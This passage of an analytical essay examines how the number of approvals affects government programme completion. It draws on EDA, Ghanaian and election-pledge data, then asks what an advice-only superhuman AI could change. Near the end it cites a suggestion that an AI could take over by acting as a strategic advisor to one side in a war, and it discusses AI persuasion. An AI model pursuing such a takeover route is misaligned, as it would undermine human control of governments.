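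Each compromise also changes the status quo for the next negotiation. Once the council has granted the exemptions, every exempt household has a legal right to keep its gas supply and can therefore veto the closure of its street's main. Suppose the city now offers these households bottled gas, and each accepts with probability 0.8. Any given home then has a 1 per cent chance of blocking the closure, and the city can close about 67 of the 100 mains, compared with 13 without the offer. The city could have closed all 100 if the council had made accepting bottled gas a condition of the exemption.

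## What completion records show

The worked examples so far have used assumed probabilities because hardly anyone has recorded how often agencies refuse. Governments do know which projects they finished, and several researchers have counted them. These counts measure the overall success rate that the multiplicative model is meant to predict, but not what happened at each approval. Most of these researchers were not testing Pressman and Wildavsky. Hupe notes that scholars in several fields have begun to study what comes between a government's intentions and its performance. They count whatever matters in their own field, and they start counting at different moments, which affects the results more than one might expect.

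### The EDA after Oakland

In 1997 a team led by Robert Burchell of Rutgers University evaluated the EDA's public works programme, which had paid for the Oakland hangar three decades earlier. The results were very different from those in Oakland. Burchell told the U.S. Senate in 1998 that local sponsors had completed 203 of 205 projects (99 per cent) as planned. They finished 185 of these on time (91 per cent) and 105 under budget (52 per cent).

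Burchell stressed that the 205 projects were not a sample. In July 1997 he had told a House subcommittee that the team took every public works project that was complete and had received its last payment in fiscal year 1990. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Reauthorization of the Economic Development Administration and the Appalachian Regional Commission* (1998). He presented this selection rule as a strength, since nobody could have picked out the good projects. But an agency usually makes its last payment when the work is done, so the team was checking for completion among projects chosen largely because they were finished.

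Two failed projects did meet the rule. Both had stopped for local financial or market reasons, and presumably the EDA closed their accounts that year. But the rule would exclude a project still waiting for a permit in 1990, or one that collapsed before the EDA had paid anything. The same study done in 1971 would have left out the Oakland hangar. Done some years later, it would have included the hangar as a completed project, but it would not have included the training plan in any year.

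If the EDA had approved 250 projects and 45 had been abandoned before final payment, the true completion rate would have been 81 per cent, but Burchell's team would still have reported 99. The Appalachian Regional Commission, which pays for similar works in a poor region of the eastern United States, commissioned an evaluation that was stricter still and included only projects started and finished between 1990 and 1997. The completion rate for its 99 projects therefore had to be 100 per cent. That rule is reasonable for a study of what finished projects achieve, but it means the study can't show how many projects get finished.

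Burchell's team also studied a second EDA programme, which helped places that had lost military bases or defence contracts. This time they counted from approval, and included all 190 projects approved between 1992 and 1995. Three of the 190 never received any money. In two cases the local sponsor had financial problems, and in the third the sponsor and the EDA's regional office disagreed. Burchell explained five failures across the two programmes, and attributed only this one to a disagreement between organisations. The other 187 projects went ahead, with these results.

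| Type of defence project | "Moved to completion" | Completed on time | At or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 97 per cent | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Planning and technical assistance | 98 per cent | 56 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Loan funds for businesses | 100 per cent | 81 per cent | 100 per cent |

The first column is less impressive than it looks. Burchell reported that all the loan funds had "moved to completion", but elsewhere in the same statement he listed 16 as completed and 21 as still in process, so the phrase must include unfinished projects. The on-time figures are too favourable because they cover only completed projects. A project approved in 1995 was counted by 1997 only if it had finished by then, which left out the slow ones. The White House figures on environmental reviews also leave out unfinished cases.

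Still, the second study limits how many early failures the first could have missed. If many EDA projects had failed soon after approval in the 1990s, more than three of the 190 should have done so. The EDA's completion rate was very likely high, though probably not quite 99 per cent.

Most of the information came from the local sponsors, who had received the grants and might want others. The researchers visited 60 of the 205 public works sites to check it. The EDA paid for the study, which it awarded by competitive tender. When a congressman asked why such a successful agency was always in danger of abolition, Burchell answered that it "must be in the business of commissioning studies to evaluate its performance". An agency that commissions studies to defend itself deserves some suspicion, but it is hard to report a sewer as finished if it doesn't exist. Sponsors could more easily claim that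 a project was on time, because they could choose which schedule to measure against.

The projects were also much simpler than Oakland's. Water and sewer works made up 43 per cent of them and industrial parks another 29 per cent. The average EDA contribution was about $660,000, one-sixteenth of the grant for the hangar. A town building a sewer does not need to negotiate with an airline about hiring. Phillip Singerman, who ran the EDA, told the senators that over the previous two years it had increased fewer than six grants a year to cover higher construction costs. In Oakland, a request for such an increase had stopped work on the hangar.

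The EDA's later record shows that an agency of the same kind, with the same legal duty to work through local bodies, can get ordinary public works built nearly every time. That record is weak evidence about projects like the hangar, because the programme had few of them.

### Schools and latrines in Ghana

Simple projects don't always get finished. For *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, Williams (2017) assembled a database of more than 14,000 small local projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimated that one-third of projects that start are never completed, and that the unfinished projects take up nearly one-fifth of all local government investment. If all of that investment went to projects like these, each unfinished one absorbed about half as much money as a finished one, roughly as one would expect if work stops partway through.

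Politicians and voters both like schools and latrines, and few organisations have to cooperate to build one. On the multiplicative model, these projects should therefore be more likely to be finished than an American industrial park. Williams attributes the failures to how local politicians make decisions together. He calls their choice dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the group has reason to abandon later what it agreed earlier, and its members cannot bind one another to the plan.

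Suppose a council represents six wards and can afford two schools a year. The sensible plan is to build two schools each year for three years. But the members for the last two wards can't be sure that the council will still want to build their schools once the others have theirs, so they insist on starting all six at once. Each school gets a third of the money it needs. The next year, new members want projects in their own areas, and the money goes to those. All six schools are left with only their foundations built, even though nobody voted against any of them.

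Williams found the evidence consistent with the main predictions of this theory, but not with explanations based on corruption or on clientelism, in which politicians hand out public benefits in return for support.

This complexity differs from the kind Pressman and Wildavsky counted because there are few participants, but they decide again every year. An unfinished school therefore needs a new clearance in each budget. If it needs money from three budgets in a row, and each renews the funding with probability 0.87, it gets finished about two-thirds of the time. The planner then needs to reduce the number of times the same people can change their minds. Williams found that fiscal institutions, the rules by which governments get and spend money, can raise completion rates. The EDA's rules may have helped in this way. Each grant was tied to a particular project, and any money left over went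 back to the Treasury, so a town could not take money from one project to start another.

The Ghanaian database includes only projects that had started, so it leaves out schools that a council discussed but never began. The one-third failure rate therefore covers construction, not the whole process from proposal to opening. The database also provides no comparison between projects that needed many approvals and projects that needed few.

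### How officials are managed

Central government agencies also build things, and they differ a great deal in how much they finish. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combines independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 Nigerian government projects were with a survey of management practices in the organisations responsible. Projects tended to be more complete where officials had more autonomy, and less complete where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring.

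An official with autonomy can settle more questions without asking a superior, so she needs fewer clearances inside her own organisation. This broadly fits Pressman and Wildavsky's argument. But the survey measured management in general, and autonomy also lets an official respond to unexpected events, which would help even if no approvals were involved. Causation could also run the other way, since organisations may give more freedom to officials who already finish their work and watch the others more closely because their projects are in trouble.

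*Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) reports a larger study in Ghana, which surveyed nearly 3,000 civil servants across every ministry and department of the central government and assessed the completion of 3,628 projects. Management practices and project completion varied enormously among these bodies. They all served under the same president, parliament and courts, so the number of veto players in the country cannot explain why some did so much better than others. The number of approvals each project needed might explain part of the difference, as might the difficulty of the work or the quality of the managers.

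### Election promises

Political scientists have also measured completion by counting the election promises that governments keep. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It counted only pledges specific enough to check afterwards, which would include "We will cut income tax by two points" but not "We will support hard-working families".

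Thomson and colleagues, in a 2016 manuscript of the same study, found that most parties in government fulfilled a high share of their pledges. *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a later book from the same project by Naurin, Royed and Thomson, concludes that governments act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time. Yet in a survey cited in the 2016 manuscript, more people disagreed than agreed, in 31 of 33 countries, that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

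Parties that governed alone fulfilled a larger share of their pledges than parties in coalitions did. Within a coalition, a party was more likely to fulfill a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if one of its partners had made a similar pledge. This is some of the best evidence that having to agree with others makes it harder for people to do what they set out to do.

Two findings fit less well with a simple count of participants. Parties governing alone did well even when they lacked a majority in parliament and needed other parties' votes for every law. A minority government can look for different allies on different bills, whereas a coalition has to keep the same partners satisfied. The model can't represent this difference because each participant in it is fixed. In the 2016 manuscript, the ideological distance between coalition partners also made no clear difference. One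 possible reason, which the researchers took from earlier work, is that parties with very different views often care about different subjects. A green party and a farmers' party, for example, might each get what it wants without blocking the other.

Some of the gap between coalitions and single parties is also unavoidable. Suppose two coalition partners make 100 pledges each, and 20 of one party's pledges contradict 20 of the other's. Even if the government carries out every decision perfectly, it can fulfil at most 180 of the 200. The other 20 go unfulfilled because voters gave neither party control, not because an agency failed to do its job.

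Many pledges count as fulfilled once parliament passes a law or a budget. The Oakland programme had passed that stage before its troubles began, so it would have counted as fulfilled. The pledge studies are therefore mostly evidence about adoption, though they also cover implementation to varying degrees. They do not measure cost or delay, except that a pledge not fulfilled before the next election counts against the party.

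### What the rates imply about approvals

The reversed formula, p = P^(1/n), estimates how reliable each clearance was from the observed completion rate P and the number of clearances n. The table gives these estimates for the EDA's public works and for the local projects in Ghana, assuming first that each project needed 70 clearances, as in Oakland, and then that it needed ten.

| Observed completion | Implied p, 70 clearances | Implied p, 10 clearances |
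|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent (EDA) | 0.9999, or one failure in about 7,000 | 0.999, or one in about 1,000 |
| Two-thirds (Ghana) | 0.994, or one in about 170 | 0.96, or one in about 25 |

If each project needed 70 clearances, agencies would have to approve more than 99 requests in 100 to match even the Ghanaian record, in which a third of projects failed.

These figures are rates of eventual approval, after any retries and compromises. Suppose agencies refuse one request in ten, and an applicant can ask up to four times, with each answer independent of the last. The chance of getting a given clearance is then 0.9999, and the chance of getting all 70 is 99 per cent. If the first answer were final, the same agencies would let through about one programme in 1,600. So a completion rate of 99 per cent is compatible with agencies that refuse one request in ten, as long as they can be persuaded to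 change their answer. A clearance also counts as granted if the applicant gave something up to get it, as the EDA did with World Airways.

A researcher could not use these rates to predict what would happen if refusals were final or if there were no time for retries. That would require knowing how often agencies refuse at first, which a record of finished buildings does not show.

The EDA estimate is also imprecise because it depends on only two abandoned projects, and a third would have raised the implied failure rate by half. The formula treats every failure as a refusal, even one caused by a flood or a contractor's bankruptcy. If some projects failed for such reasons, agencies must have approved requests even more often than the table implies.

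Nobody knows n, the number of approvals a project needs, either. The 70 clearances that Pressman and Wildavsky counted in Oakland covered a programme of several large projects, so a single sewer probably needed far fewer, though it may have needed more than outsiders would guess. Burchell told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an EDA file on one public works project was 12 inches thick. The completion studies report success rates, which Alexander complained that Pressman and Wildavsky lacked, but they don't count approvals.

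### Which plans get into the figures

All these studies cover only projects that somebody had decided were worth attempting. Officials try not to start projects they expect to fail, so the ones they start are not typical of the ones they could have started. At the EDA, local bodies proposed projects, and Burchell said the regional offices reviewed them intensively before any were approved.

Suppose a government has 1,000 possible projects. Half are short projects that need five approvals, half are long ones that need 50, and each approval has a 98 per cent chance of being granted. The government would complete 90 per cent of the short projects and 36 per cent of the long ones, or 63 per cent overall, if it tried them all. But officials can roughly tell which projects are long, and they avoid 450 of them because of the approvals needed. They start 450 short projects and 50 long ones, and complete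 85 per cent of these. Someone who saw only this record might wrongly conclude that approvals seldom stop projects, because it leaves out the ones officials never tried.

Thomson and colleagues raise the same problem with election pledges. Parties that expect more obstacles may make more modest promises and then keep them. If so, the real effect of sharing power is larger than the measured one. They add that parties sometimes have good reason to make promises they may be unable to keep, which would weaken this bias.

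Selection can also make complexity look more harmful than it is, because difficult tasks tend to need more agencies. Retraining unemployed people takes employers, colleges and a welfare department, and it would be hard even if they all belonged to one organisation. Suppose that difficult projects succeed 60 per cent of the time and easy ones 90 per cent, however many agencies take part. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of each, and that 80 per cent of the difficult projects involve many agencies, compared with 20 per cent of the easy ones. Projects with many agencies will then succeed 66 per cent of the time, and projects with few will succeed 84 per cent. A researcher who compared only these two rates would blame the 18-point difference on the extra agencies, even though they did no harm.

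Third, complicated projects may get started only when they have unusually strong support. A mayor may agree to a small repair without much thought but insist on signed commitments before starting a project that needs eight partners. The complicated projects in the record would then be completed nearly as often as the simple ones, and extra participants would seem harmless even if they would ruin a project with average support.

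These biases push in different directions and nobody has measured their size, so collecting more records of the same kind would not remove them. A better test would give the same task to governments that differ in the number of approvals they need. European Union directives come close, because each requires all member states to achieve the same result by the same date. Markus Haverland's *National Adaptation to European Integration* (2000) compares how Germany, the Netherlands and Britain implemented a directive on packaging waste. He argued that the number of veto points facing the central government tended to shape both the pace and the quality of implementation, whether or not the directive suited the country's existing rules. This design is much better than comparing different projects in different places, but the three countries differ in many ways besides their veto points, and the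 findings may not apply to subjects other than packaging.

### Completion, delay and fidelity

The claim that more participants make a programme fail is really three claims, about completion, delay and fidelity, and the evidence for them differs.

The claim about completion has the weakest support. The EDA finished nearly all of its ordinary public works while working through local governments, and Ghana's districts left a third of their projects unfinished with few organisations involved. In Ghana, the risk that money would run out or politicians would change their minds seems to have mattered more than the number of approvals. None of these studies compared completion rates by the number of approvals each project needed, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. But the EDA's figures are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original formula predicts for 70 approvals,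 each with a 95 per cent chance of success, unless its projects needed very few approvals or its applicants nearly always got a second chance.

The claim that joint action causes delay is better supported. When one agency has to wait for another, an extra step adds time almost by definition, and the broadband programme and the Oregon highway files both contain such delays. The EDA's own figures show that 1 per cent of the projects in its public works programme failed, while about 9 per cent of the completed ones were late. Among the completed defence projects, a fifth of the construction work was late, and so was nearly half of the planning and technical assistance. Perhaps it takes longer to get a town's businesses, residents and officials to support a plan than to do construction work, although planning studies may also have had looser deadlines. Burchell did not report how many organisations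 took part in the late projects, so the evidence linking delay to the number of participants still comes mainly from case studies and Haverland's comparison.

The election pledges are the best evidence for the claim about fidelity, meaning how closely the result matches the original aim. Across thousands of pledges in a dozen countries, parties that shared power did less of what they had promised. This is strong evidence that partners change a policy before parliament adopts it. There is much less evidence about changes made afterwards by the agencies and companies that carry it out, because few researchers have compared finished results with original aims on a large scale.

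The EDA studies show how hard that comparison is. Burchell reported that 96 per cent of the public works projects had produced permanent jobs six years after completion, at a cost to the EDA of about $3,060 for each job created or retained. That is much less than the roughly $8,000 per job that the agency expected in Oakland. In *Economic Development* (1999), GAO examined a follow-up report on the programme and asked, among other things, whether its estimates included jobs that had only moved from elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service still listed open questions about the Rutgers work in 2002. The EDA later hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton to redo the analysis with GAO's criticisms in mind, and the new results largely agreed with the old ones.

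The EDA's performance measures dealt mainly with the number and type of jobs and the amount of other money a project attracted. They did not focus on whether the people hired had been out of work, although employing such people was the purpose of the hiring terms in Oakland. An evaluator who applied these measures to the hangar a few years after it opened would have found a finished building, a private employer and permanent jobs, and could have recorded it as a success.

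## What a superhuman adviser could and could not change

Suppose a government has an AI that plans better than any person but can only give advice, and the government must still act through its existing agencies, courts and officials. Even if that AI had written the Oakland training plan, HEW could still have vetoed it.

A superhuman adviser could prevent most refused clearances if agencies refuse mostly because applicants make mistakes. But agencies that refuse because a plan would harm them will probably refuse a cleverly written version of it too.

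### Why clearances fail

A failed clearance usually has at least one of five causes.

| Cause | What an adviser can do | What still depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Find the rule, figure or forecast that an official lacks | Whether the official believes it |
| Poor design | Find a plan that works better or needs fewer approvals | Whether anyone adopts it |
| Conflicting interests | Find a deal that everyone prefers to no deal, if one exists | Whether the parties keep their promises |
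| Lack of legal authority | Find another lawful route, or draft a new law | Consent, or a vote to change the law |
| Physical or procedural time | Start slow steps early and run them together | How long each step takes |

Missing knowledge is the easiest of these to fix. An adviser could answer officials' questions in minutes, which would shorten the delays Boulay attributed to a lack of information. It could also check an application against every relevant rule before anyone submitted it. But reviewers could use advisers too, and would then find faults they now miss. If HEW had good reasons for its veto, better information would have brought the veto sooner and saved Oakland almost two years of negotiation, but the city's unemployed residents would still have had no training.

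Better design might matter more, because it could improve even programmes that get all their approvals. For example, a planner who could predict traffic accurately might not have built the highway that failed to ease congestion.

Design also requires a decision about what a programme is for. Farrell and Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that agencies constantly have to weigh goals that nobody can measure on a single scale. One of their examples, taken from the political scientist Herbert Simon, is the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving unemployed people immediate help. An adviser could estimate how much of one goal the agency would have to give up to get more of the other, but somebody would still have to choose. The EDA's conflicting aims in Oakland required the same kind of choice.

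Conflicting interests are harder to deal with. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm suggesting that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for their water, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets dug up. Many poor countries also have armed gangs that buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way to overcome them.

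This is too pessimistic about some conflicts. Suppose a new water system would be worth $50 million to a city's residents after they had paid for it, but would cost the water workers $8 million and the shopkeepers $4 million. The city could compensate both groups and still gain $38 million. An adviser could work out the terms, and Fukuyama himself says that such cities lack a plan for putting the system in place. But the workers would have to believe that the city would keep paying them after it had installed the system. Williams traced Ghana's unfinished schools to a similar problem. An adviser can show two parties that they would both gain from a promise, but it cannot make them keep it. If the gangs earn more from the shortage than the whole system is worth, there may be no deal that both sides would accept.

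A very capable adviser might instead talk people out of their objections. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stand by their prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, approvals will be easier to get but will no longer protect the people who give them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can build an AI to give excellent advice without also building it to get that advice accepted. He adds that competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

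An adviser can do less about a lack of legal authority. If the Oakland training plan legally needed HEW's consent, an adviser might have found money that came without this condition. Otherwise it could have drafted a new law, but then the House, the Senate and the President would also have had to agree.

Other steps take a fixed time, however well anyone plans them. Concrete has to set, and a medical trial that follows each patient for a year takes at least a year. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments. Public notice periods and court calendars cause similar waits. An adviser can tell officials to start the process earlier, but only a change in the rules can shorten the wait.

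### What better odds are worth

An adviser could make each approval more likely or design a programme that needs fewer approvals. The table shows the chance of success when every refusal is final.

| Chance of each clearance | 70 clearances | 20 clearances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 0.99 | 49 per cent | 82 per cent |

Raising the chance of each clearance from 95 to 99 per cent means preventing four refusals out of five, which is a lot to expect. Suppose that missing knowledge and poor design cause half of all refusals, and that the adviser prevents all of these but no others. Each clearance then has a 97.5 per cent chance, and the whole programme has a 17 per cent chance of success. If the adviser can also prevent half of the refusals that come from conflict, law and time, the programme's chance rises to 41 per cent. Nobody has counted the causes of refusals on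 a large scale, so the true effect could be well above or below these figures.

Cutting the number of clearances to 20 might be more realistic, because a planner can sometimes do it without changing anyone's mind. But some clearances exist because a programme is trying to do something difficult, and a simpler version, such as the Oakland hangar without its hiring terms, might not be worth funding.

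The table also overstates how much an adviser would help a government that can ask again after a refusal. With one retry after each refusal, 70 clearances at 95 per cent already give an 84 per cent chance of success, and an adviser who raises each chance to 99 per cent increases this to 99 per cent. That gain is useful but much smaller than the rise from 2.8 to 49 per cent without retries. The EDA finished nearly all of its ordinary public works in the 1990s, so an adviser could hardly have raised its completion rate. An adviser might have made the works faster or better, and might have made officials willing to try projects they had avoided as too complicated.

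### Choosing a plan that others will adopt

A planner who cares about results should not simply recommend the policy that would do the most good if everyone agreed to it. The economist Richard Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, proposed multiplying each policy's net benefit by its chance of adoption and choosing the policy with the highest result:

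expected value = chance of adoption × net benefit

Suppose one plan is worth 20 and needs five clearances, while another is worth 100 and needs 70. If each clearance has a 95 per cent chance of being granted, the small plan has an expected value of 15.5 and the large plan only 2.8. An adviser that ignored the clearances would recommend the large plan, and the government would usually get nothing.

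The answer changes if the adviser can also make approvals more likely. If each clearance has a 99 per cent chance of approval, the small plan has an expected value of 19 and the large plan 49. The two plans have equal expected value at 97.6 per cent. If a government thinks its agencies approve 98 per cent of requests but the true rate is 96, it will therefore choose the large plan and get about a third of the expected value of the small one. Even a superhuman adviser would need records of past requests to estimate the rate this precisely, and few such records exist.

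Zeckhauser also reviewed ten major environmental proposals that Congress considered between 1970 and 1977 to see how politicians improve a policy's chances. Politicians had made some effort to soften the costs to the losers in every proposal that passed, and less effort on average in those that failed. Some of the successful bills gave money to places that would otherwise have lost out, and others phased in their requirements or left it unclear who would pay. An adviser could probably design such terms better than a congressional committee.

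In Zeckhauser's simple model of lobbying, a proposal's chance of passing can depend heavily on how its losses are distributed. Two people gain 100 each from a proposal and two others lose 100 each, and everyone decides how hard to campaign. The proposal passes 39 per cent of the time. If the same total loss falls on 100 people at 2 each, the proposal passes 90 per cent of the time, because hardly any of the losers think it worth fighting. The gains equal the losses in both cases, so the proposal has no net benefit. An adviser told to maximise the chance of adoption would recommend spreading the losses and would achieve nothing of value. Maximising the chance of adoption multiplied by the net benefit avoids this mistake, as long as the adviser counts the small losses too.

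Better knowledge can make agreement harder. In one of Zeckhauser's examples, the Environmental Protection Agency expects a new standard to cost a factory $1 million, and the company expects $5 million. Both can accept a rule that relaxes the standard if the cost reaches $3 million, because each expects to be proved right. If an adviser convinced both that the cost would be $5 million, the agency would know that the standard would be relaxed and might refuse the deal. In another example, a bill gives each of three firms a one-in-three chance of losing $200,000. Each firm's expected loss is about $67,000, and none will lobby against the bill unless it expects to lose at least $100,000. If an adviser identified the loser in advance, that firm would expect to lose the full $200,000 and would oppose the bill.

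The stage at which a plan is likely to fail matters too. Zeckhauser separates the chances that a law passes, that an agency implements it and that the courts uphold it. Suppose these chances are 90, 50 and 80 per cent for a vague bill, and 60, 90 and 90 per cent for a precise one. The vague bill is more likely to pass, but it has only a 36 per cent chance of taking effect, compared with 49 per cent for the precise one. An adviser that worked only for the legislators might never consider the later stages.

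A government that can try another plan after a failure should be bolder. Suppose the plans worth 20 and 100 are alternatives, and each clearance again has a 95 per cent chance of being granted. Trying the large plan first, and the small one if that fails, has an expected value of 17.8, compared with 16.1 for trying the small plan first. The large plan should therefore go first unless waiting would reduce the value of the second attempt by more than about 12 per cent. If each request takes three weeks, the large plan would take a little over a year, on average, to succeed or fail.

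An adviser could shorten that year by working out which agency was most likely to refuse and telling officials to ask it first. In Oakland this might not have changed HEW's answer, but the other agencies could have stopped work on the training plan much sooner. Asking the likely objector first conflicts with Bowen's bandwagon tactic of starting with allies, so the adviser would have to judge whether an ally's support was likely to win that agency over.

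### Fixed plans and replanning

Nobody can reliably beat a good chess player with a list of moves written before the game, because the right move depends on what the opponent has just done. Even if the list's writer could predict each of the opponent's 40 replies with 98 per cent accuracy, all 40 predictions would be right only 45 per cent of the time. The writer could add instructions for other replies, but three plausible replies at each of 40 moves would produce about 12 quintillion possible games. It is far easier to choose each move after seeing the opponent's last one.

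A fixed plan, whose steps are all set at the start, has the same weakness in government. An adviser in 1966 could have warned that the Oakland hangar might go over budget, but it could hardly have foreseen how large the overrun would be and how everyone would respond. Officials are not all trying to defeat the plan, and many do the same thing every year, so parts of a programme are more predictable than a chess game. Other parts are less predictable, because elections and new laws can change the rules halfway through.

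Replanning means revising the remaining steps of a plan after seeing the result of each completed step. Drexler notes that people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so a government can adopt one without committing to it for long. An advice-only AI could help with every revision, as long as officials kept asking it.

Suppose a programme has 70 steps and each goes as predicted 95 per cent of the time. A plan that fails at the first surprise succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If an adviser can find a way around 95 per cent of surprises, the programme succeeds 84 per cent of the time. However, the adviser has to hear about each surprise, and somebody has to act on the new advice.

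| Conditions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 3 per cent |
| Replanning, with accurate reports and full cooperation | 84 per cent |
| Officials report only 80 per cent of surprises accurately | 43 per cent |
| They also follow only 80 per cent of the new advice | 25 per cent |

In this example, imperfect reports and cooperation reduce the programme's chance of success by more than two-thirds, although the quality of the advice stays the same. Changing the plan can also require new approvals. If every change needs two more, each with a 95 per cent chance of being granted, the chance of success falls from 84 to 61 per cent even when officials report everything and do as the adviser suggests.

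Reports have to be fast and honest. If an agency reports every three months, an adviser that can replan in a second will still hear about the average problem more than six weeks late. Officials also often have reasons to hide bad news. Farrell and Shalizi describe how China's leaders judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, which encouraged the administrators to manipulate the figures. They expect leaders who use AI-written reports to face the same problem, because officials can influence the documents the AI reads.

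False reports can turn good planning into a disaster. In Maoist China, as Farrell and Shalizi recount, provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. An adviser that trusted their reports might have recommended taking the grain. A superhuman adviser would probably check the reports against other evidence, such as satellite pictures or railway records, and catch many lies. But it would need access to that evidence, and the officials who wrote the false reports might control some of it.

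Officials may be unable to check the advice they receive. *Superintelligence 15* discusses an AI that describes the results of a plan before anyone carries it out. The description has to leave out nearly everything, because the future is too complicated to explain in a short conversation. If the AI misunderstands what its users care about, it may leave out the detail that would have made them object. More thorough checking would help, but officials who insisted on understanding every decision could slow the work down badly.

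Drexler is more optimistic. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that a person in a hurry could choose from a short list. That works if every option is good, but less well for an official who must later explain the choice to a court or an auditor and knows only that the AI recommended it.

Officials could test an adviser on predictions that can be checked quickly. If it correctly predicted the results of 300 agency reviews in a row, they could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar reviews was below 1 per cent. Reviews that last a few weeks would provide this evidence within months if there were enough of them. Similar evidence about ten-year plans would take decades to gather, and an adviser that predicts reviews perfectly could still misjudge what a government wants from a ten-year plan.

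Officials can make replanning easier by approving some changes in advance. A grant agreement might let a city move up to 10 per cent of the money between projects without asking again. Drexler suggests something similar for emergencies, where a strategy people have already approved could allow a great deal of flexibility. The adviser would then have room to respond to surprises, but officials would have less control over what happened afterwards.

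### How much faster government could go

Suppose analysis takes a share a of a programme's time, and an adviser makes the analysis s times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If analysis takes 20 per cent of a programme's time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole programme 1.22 times, and making it instantaneous raises this only to 1.25 times. With instant analysis, the 221-week programme from the earlier example would still take 177 weeks, and a more intelligent adviser could not shorten it further by doing the same analysis better. Instant analysis would make a programme ten times as fast only if analysis took up 90 per cent of its time.

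Narayanan and Kapoor find that the tasks AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already sped up much of that work, while regulation and other outside constraints slow the rest of the process. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. They also warn that in competitive fields such as law, AI can lead both sides to produce more work without much benefit to society. If a developer uses AI to write a longer application and its opponents use AI to write more objections, the reviewer may need more time than before.

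Amdahl's law limits how fast officials can follow a given procedure, but an adviser might recommend a different one. Arranging the 70 clearances in seven stages of ten cut the average time from 221 weeks to 65, much more than instant analysis alone would save. If analysis took a fifth of those 65 weeks, doing it instantly would cut the total to 52, more than four times as fast as the original. Some of the best advice might therefore concern ordinary matters, such as which forms to send together, though human planners may already have combined the reviews that can run at the same time.

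*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses what happens if AI speeds up technology much more than government. In one of its thought experiments, technology changes as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so people have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it. The paper forecasts that AI could bring a century of progress within a decade. AI advisers might help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. At ten times the usual rate of progress, the 177-week programme would have to survive about 34 years' worth of technological change before it was finished.

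Forethought therefore recommends preparing institutions in advance. Governments could remove rules that needlessly hinder their use of advanced AI, and start building tools that help people make decisions and reach agreements. Some preparations have to come early because they need cooperation that may later disappear. For example, countries might agree to share the benefits of powerful AI while none knows which will have it first, but a country that was already ahead would have less reason to sign.

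### Whether advice could give a decisive lead

Bostrom's warning that people could misuse an oracle holds even if governments are bad at ordinary programmes. A ruler who wanted a decisive strategic advantage could ask for a plan that needed very few approvals, and some government actions need hardly any. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company disabled the models for every customer within hours, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts. The federal broadband programme, by contrast, needed 249 weeks to approve 56 plans. The record of public works and broadband may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous an oracle would be, because its user would choose quicker actions where possible.

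A ruler would still need other people for many of the largest projects. A new weapon needs factories, materials and trained operators, which an order to build it does not provide. But officials who already control an army or a secret research programme have fewer outsiders to persuade. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another summary of part of Bostrom's book, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might take over by acting as a "strategic advisor" to one side in a war between humans. That side would supply the soldiers and the authority, so the AI would not need to fight.

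Kokotajlo later wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander and others. In it, governments that rely on superhuman AI let new industries grow in special economic zones that are exempt from much of the usual regulation. Approvals matter less in this scenario because a race between the United States and China gives leaders a strong reason to remove them.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of factories, which had to reorganise and change their business models to make use of electricity. He and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve rapidly, because many of the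 limits lie outside the technology and cannot be removed by better design. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that superintelligent AI may be too different from earlier technologies for such comparisons to hold.

A crucial disagreement is over what governments would do under pressure. Air traffic control shows that a government can tolerate an expensive delay for decades, but not what it would do if it thought a rival would gain control of the world's most powerful technology within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that many of the limits on AI *should* lie outside the technology itself, so their view is partly a recommendation to keep those limits. A government could reject that recommendation, which would make their prediction less likely to come true.

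Any advantage also depends on what rivals can do. Suppose one government needs 70 clearances for a programme and its rival needs 20, and each clearance has a 95 per cent chance of being granted.

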